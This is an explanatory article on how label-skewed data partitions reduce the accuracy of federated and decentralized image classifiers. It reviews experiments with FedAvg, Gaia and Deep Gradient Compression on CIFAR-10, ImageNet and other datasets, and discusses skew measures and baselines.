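# How label-skewed data partitions reduce the accuracy of federated and decentralized deep learning

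## What is a label-skewed partition, and what is it compared with?

In federated learning, several computers train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its own data. The computers, which may be phones, hospital servers or a company's data centers on different continents, exchange only the model or changes to it. Researchers at Google introduced the name in 2016 for training on phones that a central server coordinates. Decentralized learning is a broader term that also covers data centers and arrangements without a server. The usual reasons for keeping data in place are privacy, laws against moving personal data across borders, and the cost of moving it.

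A data partition is label-skewed when the mix of classes differs between participants. For example, cameras in Australia photograph kangaroos more often than cameras in Norway do. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data* that engineers who spread training over many processors in one building first distribute the data evenly. Federated learning can't do this because it leaves the data in place. With label skew, the shared model is usually less accurate than if the same images had been pooled and distributed at random. The size of the loss depends on the training algorithm, how the experimenter produced the skew, and which accuracies are compared.

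### Training on one machine and on several

An image classifier takes an image x and returns a probability for each class. Its output depends on its weights w, often millions of numbers. The loss on one labelled image is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability, and training looks for weights that make the average loss f(w) small. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does this in many short steps. It draws a minibatch b, typically a few dozen images, computes the gradient of the loss on them (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the weights a little the other way:

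w ← w − η ∇ℓ(w; b)

Here η is the learning rate. The gradient from one minibatch is noisy, but if the images are drawn at random from the whole dataset, the noise averages out and the expected step points down the slope of f.

K workers each train on their own share of the n training images. Worker k holds n_k images, and F_k(w) is the average loss on them. For any partition, the overall loss is the weighted average f(w) = Σ (n_k/n) F_k(w). If the images are assigned to workers at random, each F_k also equals f in expectation. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) defines the IID (independent and identically distributed) assumption as this equality. Without random assignment, F_k can be an arbitrarily poor approximation of f.

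Under full synchronization, or bulk synchronous parallel training (BSP), workers never rely on that stand-in for more than one step. All workers start the step with identical weights, and each computes a gradient g_k on a minibatch of its own images. The workers then exchange and average these gradients and apply the same update, so their weights are identical again. *The Non-IID Data Quagmire of Decentralized Machine Learning* (Hsieh, Phanishayee and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten equal classes. Five workers drew 20 images each, so every step used 100. Even if each worker holds only two of the ten classes, those 100 images span all ten. With workers of equal size, the partition does not change the expected average gradient, provided that the network processes each image independently of the rest of its minibatch.

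Full synchronization sends a lot of data because every step requires sending a gradient as large as the model, which is 97 megabytes for the widely used network ResNet-50. In *Gaia*, Hsieh, Harlap and colleagues (2017) measured the bandwidth between eleven Amazon data-center regions and found that it averaged one fifteenth of the bandwidth inside a single center. Researchers have therefore developed a family of algorithms that communicate less.

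The best known is Federated Averaging (FedAvg), from McMahan and colleagues. One round goes like this:

1. The server picks a random fraction of the workers and sends them the current weights w_t.
2. Each chosen worker runs ordinary SGD on its own images, making E passes through them in minibatches of size B. That comes to E·n_k/B local steps, the steps a worker takes between two synchronizations.
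3. Each worker sends its new weights w^k to the server.
4. The server averages them, weighting each worker by its number of images, and the result is w_{t+1}.

A worker with 600 images, a minibatch size of 10 and five passes takes 300 local steps before it receives anything from the other workers. With a single local step, the scheme is equivalent to synchronous training, because each worker returns w_t − η g_k and the average of these is w_t minus η times the average gradient. The equivalence fails from the second local step on, because each worker then computes its gradient at different parameters, which it has updated using only its own data. Hsieh and colleagues (2020) simplified the procedure slightly: every worker took part in every round, the average was unweighted, and workers took a fixed number of local steps between averages (20 in the main CIFAR-10 runs).

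In Gaia, each worker (a whole data center in the original design) has its own copy of the model. A worker shares its accumulated change to a weight only once that change exceeds a set percentage of the weight's value. Smaller changes stay local, so the copies agree only approximately.

Deep Gradient Compression (Lin, Han and colleagues, 2017) synchronizes at every step but sends only the largest accumulated gradients. It withholds 75% of gradients at first and 99.9% after a warm-up period. The withheld gradients accumulate at the worker until they are large enough to send, so at the final setting most weights receive an update only every 600 to 1,000 steps.

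### Label skew and its neighbours

The labelled images at worker k follow a joint distribution P_k(x, y), where x is an image and y is its class. This distribution is the product of P_k(y), how common each class is, and P_k(x | y), what images of a given class look like. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey whose taxonomy later studies adopt, defines label skew as a difference in P(y) between workers, while P(x | y) may stay the same. Vicente (2025), in *Modular Federated Learning*, gives the example of identical garden cameras in two countries. In one country, no garden has a cactus, so the camera there never produces the label "cactus".

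Other differences between workers often accompany it:

- Feature skew: images of the same class look different from place to place. Cats have different coats, people form their digits differently, and parked cars wear snow only in some regions.
- Quantity skew: some workers hold far more images than others, though the mix may be the same.
- Conflicting labels: the same input carries different labels at different workers, as when two people disagree about whether a sentence is friendly. The literature calls this concept shift.

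Many authors define feature skew loosely, as any difference in P(x), the overall distribution of images. That definition also covers label skew, because a worker with only cats has a different P(x) from a worker with only trucks. Holding P(x | y), the distribution of images within each class, fixed across workers separates label skew from feature skew. It also makes every worker's expected loss a weighted sum of the same per-class losses, in which only the weights, the class shares, differ between workers. *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2018) uses this form in its analysis.

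Under label skew, unlike with conflicting labels, a single model can be right for every worker, at least where it is clear what an image shows. A model trained on the pooled images would work for all of them, so if joint training produces a less accurate model, the problem is in the training.

### Four ways to build a skewed partition

Real collections usually mix these kinds of difference. To study label skew alone, researchers therefore split a public dataset by label. Li, Diao and colleagues (2021) argue in *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* that this lets them set and measure the imbalance, but they acknowledge that such partitions may not capture real distributions. Their benchmark is called NIID-Bench.

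The most extreme label-skewed partition is the exclusive partition, in which each class exists at only one worker. If CIFAR-10 is split this way among five workers, each worker gets two classes and 10,000 images. With ten workers, each gets one class and 5,000 images. In face recognition, each person is a class, so all photographs of one person are held by the same worker.

A second procedure fixes the number of classes per worker but lets several workers hold the same class. McMahan and colleagues sorted the 60,000 handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset by label, cut the sorted list into 200 shards of 300 images, and gave each of 100 workers two shards. Most workers ended up with two digits, and many workers held each digit. Li and colleagues generalize this procedure by assigning k random classes to each worker and splitting each class's images equally among the workers that hold it.

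The third procedure draws the skew at random from a Dirichlet distribution. Each draw is a list of non-negative shares that add up to one, and a concentration parameter, usually written alpha, controls how even the shares tend to be. Large values of alpha give nearly equal shares, while small values put almost everything on one entry. The term "Dirichlet partition" refers to two different procedures.

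*Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (Hsu, Qi and Brown, 2019) draws one list of class proportions for each of 100 workers, then gives each worker exactly 500 CIFAR-10 images in those proportions. NIID-Bench instead draws one list per class, which sets how that class's images are split among the workers. A worker may get large shares of several classes or small shares of all of them, so the workers also end up with different numbers of images, which adds some quantity skew to the label skew.

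The parameters also differ, so a value of 0.5 in one paper is not equivalent to 0.5 in the other. Hsu and colleagues divide α equally among the ten classes, whereas the standard notation in NIID-Bench gives every worker the full value of its parameter, β. Under Hsu and colleagues' procedure, two images at the same worker belong to the same class with probability (1 + α/10)/(1 + α). This is 0.92 for α = 0.1, 0.55 for α = 1 and 0.18 for α = 10, compared with 0.10 for a perfectly even mix.

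The fourth procedure, from Hsieh and colleagues' 2020 study, divides a set percentage of the dataset by label, as in an exclusive partition, and distributes the rest at random. At "40% non-IID", every worker has some images of every class, plus extra images of the classes assigned to it.

### Two measures of skew

Because the procedures have such different settings, comparing them takes a measure computed from the class shares themselves. The label distance of worker k is the sum over classes of the absolute difference between its share of class i, p_k(i), and the overall share p(i):

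label distance = Σ |p_k(i) − p(i)|

Zhao and colleagues use the name earth mover's distance (EMD) for the sum, over all classes, of the absolute difference between a worker's share of each class and the overall share. Most of the literature uses the same name. With ten balanced classes, every overall share is 0.1. A worker with a single class differs by 0.9 on that class and by 0.1 on each of the nine others, so its EMD is 0.9 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.8, the maximum. A worker with two equal classes has an EMD of 2 × 0.4 + 8 × 0.1 = 1.6.

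The Hellinger distance compares two workers with each other instead. Jimenez, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning*, use it to grade their partitions:

H = (1/√2) · √( Σ (√p₁(i) − √p₂(i))² )

The Hellinger distance H between two workers' label mixes runs from 0, when the mixes are identical, to 1, when the workers have no class in common. In the second case, each class contributes the full share of the one worker that holds it, so the contributions add up to 2 and H = √2/√2 = 1. For 30 workers on CIFAR-10, Jimenez and colleagues matched a Dirichlet alpha of 1,000 to a Hellinger distance of about 0 and an alpha of 0.03 to about 0.9.

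The two measures can disagree, as a few worked examples with ten balanced classes show. The examples assume that all workers hold the same amount of data and that there are no random fluctuations.

| Partition | Label distance of each worker | Hellinger distance between two workers |
|---|---|---|
| IID | 0 | 0 |
| Five workers, 40% of data sorted by label | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Five workers, 80% of data sorted by label | 1.28 | 0.72 |
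| Two-class workers that share one class | 1.6 | 0.71 |
| Exclusive, two workers | 1.0 | 1 |
| Exclusive, five workers | 1.6 | 1 |
| Exclusive, ten workers | 1.8 | 1 |

The Hellinger distance is 1 for every exclusive partition, regardless of the number of workers. For these partitions, the label distance rises with the number of workers, because each worker's mix of classes moves further from the overall mix. But the label distance does not depend on whether other workers hold the same classes, so a worker with two classes has a label distance of 1.6 whether or not another worker shares one of them.

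### What counts as a loss

Accuracy here means the accuracy of one global model on a test set that contains all the classes, regardless of which classes each worker holds. A model that perfectly recognized one worker's two CIFAR-10 classes and no others would score 20% on this test, though it might be all that worker needs. Personalized federated learning aims to meet such individual needs by fitting a separate model to each worker. A new participant with no training data, or with too few examples of some class, needs a global model.

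Accuracy loss is the drop in accuracy on this test, in percentage points, from one of two baselines. One is full synchronization on an IID partition, which Hsieh and colleagues use throughout their 2020 study. It shows how far a result is from the best that ordinary training achieves with the same images. Zhao and colleagues' comparison of FedAvg with SGD on pooled, shuffled data is similar, because they give SGD a minibatch ten times as large to match their ten workers.

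The other baseline is the same algorithm on an IID partition. Only the placement of the images changes, so the difference in accuracy isolates the effect of skew, whereas the difference from the first baseline also includes any accuracy the algorithm loses on IID data. The two baselines are often nearly equal, because Hsieh and colleagues chose each algorithm's communication setting with the aim of matching full synchronization on IID data. The gap is wide where that failed. For example, ResNet20 trained with FedAvg on an exclusive partition, with 20 local steps, loses 55.6 points relative to the first baseline and 45.7 relative to the second.

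With either baseline, researchers must also decide how much to tune the skewed runs. Hsieh and colleagues tuned the learning rate and other hyperparameters for full synchronization on IID data, then used the same values in all other runs. Hsu and colleagues instead searched for the best learning rate at each level of skew. They found that the range of good learning rates was much narrower under strong skew, especially when few workers took part in each round. Accuracy losses measured with fixed hyperparameters may therefore include some that better tuning would recover.

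## How much accuracy do image classifiers lose when no two workers share a class?

When no two workers share a class, an image classifier may lose no accuracy or fail completely, depending on the network, the training algorithm and the dataset. Hsieh and colleagues (2020) made the broadest set of measurements. They split CIFAR-10 among five workers, with two classes each, and trained four image classifiers: the small LeNet (1998), AlexNet (2012), GoogLeNet (2015) and the 20-layer ResNet20 (2016). Of the four, only ResNet20 has batch normalization layers, which rescale their inputs by the mean and variance of the current minibatch.

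They trained each network with full synchronization, Gaia, FedAvg and Deep Gradient Compression, on both an IID partition and the exclusive one. Every run lasted 128 epochs (passes through the data), and the learning rate fell by a factor of ten at epochs 64 and 96. With these settings, full synchronization on IID data matched the accuracy reported in each network's original paper.

The default settings of the three communication-saving algorithms cut communication by a factor of 15 to 20. Gaia used a threshold of 10%, and FedAvg used 20 local steps. Deep Gradient Compression warmed up for eight epochs at each of four milder compression levels, so it did not reach its final level until epoch 33.

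The table gives test accuracy in percent, first on the IID partition and then on the exclusive one.

| Algorithm | LeNet | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full synchronization | 77.4 → 76.6 | 74.9 → 75.0 | 79.1 → 78.9 | 83.7 → 44.3 |
| Gaia | 76.7 → 10.0 | 73.0 → 10.0 | 78.4 → 68.0 | 84.0 → 45.1 |
| FedAvg | 79.1 → 10.1 | 73.4 → 59.4 | 76.3 → 64.0 | 73.8 → 28.1 |
| Deep Gradient Compression | 80.3 → 47.2 | 75.5 → 72.3 | 78.3 → 10.0 | 10.0 → 10.0 |

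On the exclusive partition, five of the twelve combinations of network and communication-saving algorithm end at 10% accuracy, which means that the network learned nothing useful. The test set has 1,000 images of each class, so a network that gives the same answer for every image scores exactly 10%.

### How much of the loss is due to skew?

The first row of the table is a control, in which workers synchronize fully but hold the same two classes each as in the rows below. AlexNet, GoogLeNet and LeNet lose at most 0.8 points in this row, so the exclusive partition does them little harm by itself. Their large losses appear when workers also communicate less. ResNet20 is the exception, because its batch normalization fails on this partition even with full synchronization.

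Hsieh and colleagues report that the three communication-saving algorithms lose 3 to 74 points of accuracy relative to full synchronization on IID data. The 74-point loss comes from ResNet20 with Deep Gradient Compression, which ends at 10% accuracy on both skewed and IID data, so that run can't show any effect of skew.

The failure on IID data is surprising in itself because Lin and colleagues, who designed the algorithm, compressed gradients 270 to 600 times without losing accuracy, according to *The Impact of Federated Learning on Distributed Remote Sensing Archives* (2026). The most likely cause is therefore this particular combination of network and training settings.

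FedAvg with ResNet20 is a milder case: 9.9 of its 55.6 points are already missing on IID data.

The next table gives every loss, recomputed from the accuracies above. The first number in each cell is the loss relative to full synchronization on IID data, and the second is relative to the same algorithm on IID data.

| Algorithm | LeNet | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaia | 67.4 / 66.7 | 64.9 / 63.0 | 11.1 / 10.4 | 38.6 / 38.9 |
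| FedAvg | 67.3 / 69.0 | 15.5 / 14.0 | 15.1 / 12.3 | 55.6 / 45.7 |
| Deep Gradient Compression | 30.2 / 33.1 | 2.6 / 3.2 | 69.1 / 68.3 | 73.7 / 0.0 |

Excluding the ResNet20 run that fails on both partitions leaves eleven combinations. All eleven are less accurate than the same algorithm on IID data, by 3.2 to 69.0 points, with a median loss of 38.9 points. The change of baseline therefore lowers the top of the range by about five points but doesn't change the overall finding. For a few combinations it makes the loss larger, because FedAvg and Deep Gradient Compression both beat full synchronization when they train LeNet on IID data.

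The four largest losses, between 63 and 69 points, all come from runs that ended at chance accuracy (10%), so each loss equals the IID accuracy minus 10. LeNet loses more than AlexNet under Gaia only because its IID accuracy was higher, so the difference does not show that skew affected it more strongly.

When no two workers share a class, ResNet20 reaches 44.3% accuracy with full synchronization and 45.1% with Gaia, so Gaia's reduced communication adds nothing to the accuracy loss. FedAvg ends 16.2 points below full synchronization.

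### Runs that fail out of order

The published tables give one accuracy per combination and no measure of spread between repeated runs. Some of the complete failures look like accidents of a particular setting, most clearly LeNet with FedAvg. It reaches 63.2% on the exclusive partition with 10 local steps and 55.6% with 50, but only 10.1% with the default of 20. If 20 local steps were enough to ruin the model, 50 should ruin it too. Compared with IID runs that use the same number of local steps, LeNet loses 16.1 points at 10 steps and 23.6 at 50. That range is a better estimate of the accuracy LeNet loses to skew under FedAvg than the 69.0 points in the table.

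AlexNet under Gaia is also more accurate with a threshold above or below the default than at the default. GoogLeNet with Deep Gradient Compression fails when each warm-up level lasts eight epochs, but reaches 61.6% with four epochs per level and 75.7% with three. With three, it loses only 3.2 points relative to the same algorithm on IID data, compared with 68.3 at the default. This is more surprising, because a shorter warm-up makes workers start withholding most of their gradients sooner and would be expected to do more damage.

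With four warm-up epochs per level, LeNet with Deep Gradient Compression ends at a higher accuracy on the exclusive partition (47.3%) than on IID data (10.0%). The algorithm was probably close to instability at these settings, so small differences between runs, rather than skew, decided whether training collapsed.

The FedAvg losses for AlexNet and GoogLeNet are probably the most reliable numbers in the table. At 20 local steps they are 14.0 and 12.3 points, which lie between the losses at 10 and at 50 steps. The smallest loss, 3.2 points for AlexNet with Deep Gradient Compression, is less reliable. With the four other warm-up lengths that Hsieh and colleagues tried, AlexNet's accuracy on the exclusive partition ranged from 1.0 point below the IID result to 2.5 points above it.

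At its default setting, each algorithm fails completely with at least one network, but none fails with all four. The result depends on both the algorithm and the network. AlexNet keeps nearly all its accuracy under Deep Gradient Compression and collapses under Gaia, while GoogLeNet does the opposite. Results for one pair of network and algorithm are therefore not a reliable guide to another.

### Would longer training or other settings help?

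Training for more epochs on the same schedule would not close the accuracy gap between the exclusive partition and IID data. Hsieh and colleagues checked that accuracy had stopped improving by the end of every experiment. Their published training curves for AlexNet and ResNet20 level off long before epoch 128. The curves for the exclusive partition have much the same shape as those for IID data, but they level off at a lower accuracy.

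A different learning-rate schedule might close some of the accuracy gap, because all the skewed runs used learning rates that suited full synchronization on IID data. In an earlier account of the same experiments, in the dissertation *Machine Learning Systems for Highly-Distributed and Rapidly-Growing Data*, Hsieh (2019) acknowledges that other training parameters could change the results on both IID and skewed partitions and leaves them to future work.

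### A thousand classes and two workers

Hsieh and colleagues repeated the experiment on ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes, and gave 500 classes to each of two workers. They used looser settings than for CIFAR-10: a threshold of 40% for Gaia, 200 local steps for FedAvg and four epochs per warm-up level for Deep Gradient Compression. The losses below are in percentage points, relative to full synchronization on IID data.

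| Algorithm | GoogLeNet | ResNet10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaia | 27.2 | 10.6 |
| FedAvg | 16.3 | 8.1 |
| Deep Gradient Compression | 0.0 | 61.7 |

GoogLeNet loses no accuracy with Deep Gradient Compression, though the same pair failed completely in the default CIFAR-10 run. With Gaia, GoogLeNet loses more than twice as much accuracy as it did on CIFAR-10. Several things changed between the two experiments, so neither difference has a clear cause. Using two workers instead of five should make the task easier, because each worker's mix of classes is closer to the overall mix (a label distance of 1.0 instead of 1.6), but the looser settings for Gaia and FedAvg should make it harder.

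The 61.7-point loss for ResNet10 is another complete failure, since guessing among 1,000 classes gives 0.1% accuracy. The published chart carries that label twice. Deep Gradient Compression probably also failed with ResNet10 on IID data, as it did with ResNet20 on CIFAR-10. If so, this loss is not evidence about the effect of skew. ResNet10 also uses batch normalization, and it loses accuracy under full synchronization too. GoogLeNet's losses under Gaia and FedAvg are therefore the strongest evidence that the problem extends to a dataset with many classes.

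### One class per worker

CIFAR-10 can be split into a still more extreme exclusive partition, with ten workers and one class each. ResNet20 did not converge when Hsieh and colleagues trained it on this partition, even under full synchronization. In 2018, Zhao and colleagues had already used FedAvg to train simpler convolutional networks on such partitions of three ten-class datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and one-second recordings of ten spoken keywords. They also tested a less extreme partition, giving each worker two shards of the sorted data, as McMahan and colleagues did, but always from different classes. That partition is not exclusive, because two workers share each class.

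The table shows accuracy losses in percentage points relative to SGD on the pooled data. Workers make one pass through their local data per round. A large minibatch has 100 examples for images and 50 for recordings, and a small one has 10.

| Classes per worker | Minibatch | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Spoken keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Large | 6.5 | 37.7 | 43.6 |
| One | Small | 11.3 | 51.3 | 54.5 |
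| Two | Large | 2.4 | 14.5 | 12.2 |
| Two | Small | 1.8 | 15.6 | 15.1 |

FedAvg on IID data came within about 1.5 points of pooled SGD on all three datasets, so the choice of baseline hardly matters in this experiment, and skew accounts for nearly all of each drop in accuracy. No run ended at chance. The worst CIFAR-10 run reached 32.8%, although each worker had seen only one class and could have minimized its own training loss by always predicting that class.

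With two classes per worker, the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 is close to the 12 to 14 points that GoogLeNet and AlexNet lost under FedAvg with five workers. The label distance is 1.6 in both experiments, although workers share classes in only one of them. The similar losses may be a coincidence, since the networks and the number of local steps differ, but they suggest that FedAvg loses much more accuracy when each worker holds one class than when each holds two, whether or not workers share classes.

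Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the one-class runs just needed more training. With the large minibatch and five local passes per round instead of one, the accuracy loss was still 37.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 43.6 points on the keyword task. They then started FedAvg from a network that SGD had already trained. On CIFAR-10, training on the one-class partition lowered this network's accuracy, which ended at 61.7%, compared with 81.5% for pooled SGD. A slow start cannot explain this drop, because the network began with good weights.

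Accuracy falls far less on MNIST than on the other two datasets under every condition. Handwritten digits are easy to tell apart, and even the worst one-class run classified 87.7% of them correctly. *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning* (2026) also reports that accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell steadily as label skew increased, while accuracy on MNIST declined only slightly until each worker held a single label. An algorithm that passes a test on MNIST with two digits per worker may therefore still do badly on harder images.

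Medical image classifiers also lose accuracy when each worker has few classes. *Aegis* (2026), a paper on a privacy defence for federated learning, includes experiments on OrganAMNIST, a set of abdominal CT images. Accuracy was 46.4% with two classes per worker and 63.5% when the partition varied the number of images per worker instead. Both runs used the privacy defence and there was no IID run, so the 17.1-point gap is only a rough estimate of the loss from label skew.

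## How does the loss grow with the degree of skew?

As label skew increases, accuracy falls slowly at first and then steeply. On CIFAR-10, a moderately uneven mix of classes lowers FedAvg's accuracy by a few percentage points at most. Most of the drop occurs as the partition approaches one class per worker.

Zhao and colleagues ran the most detailed series, training the same networks at eight label distances. For each distance, they drew a list of ten class shares and gave it to the first of ten workers. The second worker got the same list shifted by one class, the third by two, and so on. All workers were therefore equally skewed, and the classes stayed balanced overall. The table gives FedAvg's accuracy in percent after 500 rounds, averaged over five such lists per distance. The loss on CIFAR-10 is the drop in accuracy from a label distance of 0.

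| Label distance | CIFAR-10 | Loss on CIFAR-10 | MNIST | Spoken keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.0 | – | 98.6 | 85.0 |
| 0.36 | 80.9 | 0.1 | 98.6 | 84.6 |
| 0.72 | 80.2 | 0.8 | 98.5 | 84.1 |
| 1.08 | 78.2 | 2.8 | 98.4 | 83.3 |
| 1.44 | 73.8 | 7.2 | 98.0 | 79.8 |
| 1.62 | 69.1 | 11.9 | 97.6 | 75.7 |
| 1.764 | 54.4 | 26.6 | 96.2 | 58.3 |
| 1.8 | 44.0 | 37.0 | 92.2 | 44.8 |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy falls by 2.8 points over the first 60% of the range, from a distance of 0 to 1.08, and by 25.1 points over the last 10%, from 1.62 to 1.8. The other two datasets follow the same pattern, though accuracy falls much less on MNIST.

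The distances in the last three rows can be converted into image counts. Above a distance of 1.6, a worker can have more than an even share of only one class, so the distance determines how much of its data belongs to that class. Each worker has 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. At 1.62, 4,550 of them show the main class and 450 show other classes. At 1.764, only 90 show other classes, and at 1.8 none do. Having 90 images from other classes (less than 2% of a worker's data) instead of none raises accuracy by 10.4 points. Increasing that number to 450 raises it by another 14.7 points.

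Accuracy varied little between the five lists at each distance, with a standard deviation of at most about one point on CIFAR-10. Zhao and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that the label distance alone is enough to estimate FedAvg's accuracy. Their partition with two classes per worker has a distance of 1.6 but reached only 67.0%, two points below the result at the larger distance of 1.62. Each worker in the two-class partition has many images of a second class and none of the other eight. A few images of many classes may be more useful than many images of a second class, but a two-point gap between separate experiments is weak evidence for this.

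### The same bend with thirty workers

Jimenez and colleagues found a similar curve when they measured skew by Hellinger distance on four datasets with 30 workers. The datasets were CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), Physionet (heart recordings in 27 classes) and Covtype (forest types identified from map data). They ran FedAvg for 40 rounds, with ten local passes per round, on ten random partitions at each level of skew. The table shows mean accuracy in percent.

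| Hellinger distance | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Physionet | Covtype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.1 | 90.7 | 58.0 | 95.0 |
| 0.25 | 65.9 | 90.4 | 57.7 | 92.1 |
| 0.5 | 63.4 | 89.9 | 55.7 | 84.9 |
| 0.75 | 58.9 | 88.2 | 50.9 | 77.6 |
| 0.9 | 43.2 | 80.4 | 41.4 | 59.1 |
| Central training | 70.5 | 90.9 | 63.7 | 95.6 |

On CIFAR-10, FedAvg's accuracy falls by 2.7 points over the first half of the distance scale and by 15.6 points between 0.75 and 0.9. Central training is 4.4 points more accurate than FedAvg even without skew, so skew accounts for 22.9 points of the 27.3-point gap at a distance of 0.9. The study's four other methods, including two designed for skewed data, also decline slowly at first and then steeply, ending between 38.8% and 44.3%.

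Jimenez and colleagues describe the pattern as a double threshold, with a noticeable decline above 0.5 and a drastic one above 0.75. But they tested only five levels of skew, and both thresholds are among those levels, so a smooth curve that bends downward would produce the same numbers.

Moderate skew usually reduces accuracy only slightly, but accuracy on Covtype falls 10 points by a distance of 0.5. Covtype is the only one of the four datasets with unbalanced classes, and Jimenez and colleagues attribute the larger drop to this imbalance. That is plausible, but one unbalanced dataset isn't enough to separate the effect of imbalance from the effects of Covtype's other differences. Results on Covtype also vary a lot between partitions, with a standard deviation of 8.7 points at the highest skew.

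The accuracy of pretrained models may change differently as skew increases. Those that Jimenez and colleagues tested did worse than an ordinary network under extreme skew. In *Geometric Prior-Guided Federated Prompt Calibration* (2025), however, the accuracy of a version of FedAvg that trains only a model's prompts fell only from 93.3% to 90.9% on CIFAR-10 as the Dirichlet parameter dropped from 0.09 to 0.01.

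### Partly sorted data and a few classes per worker

Hsieh and colleagues varied the share of CIFAR-10 that they sorted by label, again with five workers. They used a version of LeNet with group normalization, which does not depend on the minibatch. With it, full synchronization loses no accuracy on the exclusive partition. Gaia, FedAvg and Deep Gradient Compression lost 1.5 to 3.0 points of accuracy relative to full synchronization on IID data when 40% of the data was sorted, and 14.4, 8.9 and 8.7 points respectively when all of it was.

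Hsieh and colleagues consider even the accuracy losses at 40% skew major, and therefore argue that label skew is a problem in the vast majority of practical settings. Zhao and colleagues measured a loss of less than one percentage point at a similar label distance (0.72, compared with 0.64 at 40% skew). The two results differ by only a point or two, and whether that matters depends on the application.

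These experiments do not cover the steepest part of the curve, because five workers with exclusive classes have a label distance of only 1.6. Deep Gradient Compression does not lose accuracy sharply at the highest levels of skew. Its accuracy was 7.4 points lower with 80% of the data sorted than with 20%, so most of its eventual 8.7-point loss had appeared by 80%.

Sorting much of the data by label can have little effect on models trained on satellite and aerial images. *The Impact of Federated Learning on Distributed Remote Sensing Archives* used FedAvg to train three networks on eight workers with 40%, 60% and 80% skew. The learning curves were nearly the same, apart from slower convergence at 80%, and the best F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) fell only slightly. The paper concludes that skew does not affect FedAvg on this dataset, but warns that a larger one might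 give different results. Even the 80% setting left a fifth of the data unsorted, so the experiment provides little evidence about exclusive partitions.

The losses are much larger when each worker has few classes. Li and colleagues trained FedAvg on CIFAR-10 with ten workers for 50 rounds, with ten local passes per round. The label distances below assume that each worker's images are split equally among its classes.

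| Partition | Label distance | Accuracy (%) | Loss against IID |
|---|---|---|---|
| IID | 0 | 70.4 | – |
| Three classes per worker | 1.4 | 58.3 | 12.1 |
| Two classes per worker | 1.6 | 49.8 | 20.6 |
| One class per worker | 1.8 | 10.0 | 60.4 |

Going from three classes to two lowers accuracy by 8.5 points, and going from two to one lowers it by 39.8, which leaves the model at chance. Accuracy falls steeply at the same point as in the series from Zhao and colleagues, but the losses are larger at every level. Li and colleagues used a different network, a tenth as many rounds and ten times as many local passes per round, so label distance alone can't predict the size of the loss from one experiment to another.

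Li and colleagues give a realistic case of one class per worker, in which a speaker-recognition model is trained on phones that each hold only their owner's voice.

### When few workers take part in each round

In most of the experiments above, every worker took part in every round. Federated learning on phones usually involves only a small fraction of the workers in each round, and Hsu and colleagues tested how this partial participation interacts with skew. They divided CIFAR-10 among 100 workers at eight values of the Dirichlet parameter alpha and trained for 10,000 rounds with 5, 10, 20 or 40 workers in each. Each result is for the best learning rate, averaged over five partitions.

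Accuracy changed markedly only at low alpha, where most workers have nearly a single class. This fits the curve from Zhao and colleagues. Under this partition procedure, the expected label distance is about 0.7 for an alpha of 10, on the flat part of the curve; 1.4 for an alpha of 1, where the decline has begun; and 1.7 for an alpha of 0.1, on the steep part.

The losses at the skewed end were large. With five workers per round and one local pass, accuracy fell to around 35%, and the worst result was 30.1%. Central training reached 86.0%. (These figures are for plain FedAvg, without the server momentum that Hsu and colleagues propose as a remedy.)

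Using more workers per round improved accuracy on skewed data, with diminishing returns, but made very little difference on IID data. This is probably because a small sample of workers can miss classes when the data is skewed. On an IID partition, any five workers together have about the right mix of classes. If each worker has one class chosen at random, forty workers cover nearly all ten classes on average, but five cover only about four, and which four changes from round to round.

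Runs with few workers also process fewer images per round, but this can't be the main cause of their lower accuracy, because the same reduction hardly hurt the IID runs.

Li and colleagues observed that when 10 of 100 workers took part in each round, accuracy on CIFAR-10 swung widely during training in most of their skewed settings. They attribute the swings to the class mix changing from round to round, which makes the average update point in very different directions.

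Some of the loss may come from slow training rather than a lower achievable accuracy. Hsu and colleagues note that runs with few workers per round had trouble converging even in 10,000 rounds. In experiments by Jimenez and colleagues, FedAvg needed 5 rounds to reach 90% of its own best accuracy on IID data and 15 at a Hellinger distance of 0.9. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of federated datasets, argues that label skew mainly slows convergence and that it affects final accuracy when the number of rounds is limited. Slow training can't explain all of the loss, however, because the skewed runs that Hsieh and colleagues tracked had stopped improving well before they ended.

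Leaving out the skewed workers is not a good solution, because their images can still be useful. *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning* reports a test with 100 workers, 90 with an even mix of classes and ten with only two, four or seven classes. Choosing among all 100 gave significantly higher accuracy than excluding those ten, although training took more rounds.

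### Does the number of workers matter?

In an exclusive partition of CIFAR-10, going from five workers to ten also raises the label distance from 1.6 to 1.8. Nearly all of the steep fall in accuracy on Zhao and colleagues' curve occurs between those two values. A simple comparison of five and ten workers would therefore mostly measure the effect of the change in skew.

Hsieh and colleagues had this problem with ResNet20. Ten workers with one class each did not converge even under full synchronization, so the researchers gave each worker a mix of 80% one class and 20% another. This kept the label distance at 1.6 but changed how the classes were distributed. Each of the five workers had equal amounts of two classes that no other worker had, whereas each of the ten workers had one dominant class, and every class appeared on more than one worker. Each of the ten also had half as many images.

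By the study's rounded figures, FedAvg ended 17 points below full synchronization on the same partition with five workers, and 36 points below it with ten. Gaia showed no loss with five workers and a 3-point loss with ten. Hsieh and colleagues take this as a sign that more workers make the problem worse. But they also report that the losses relative to full synchronization on IID data were about the same for five and ten workers. Both can be true only if full synchronization did better on the ten-worker partition. The wider gap then comes mainly from a better reference result, and gives little reason to think that FedAvg performs worse with ten workers.

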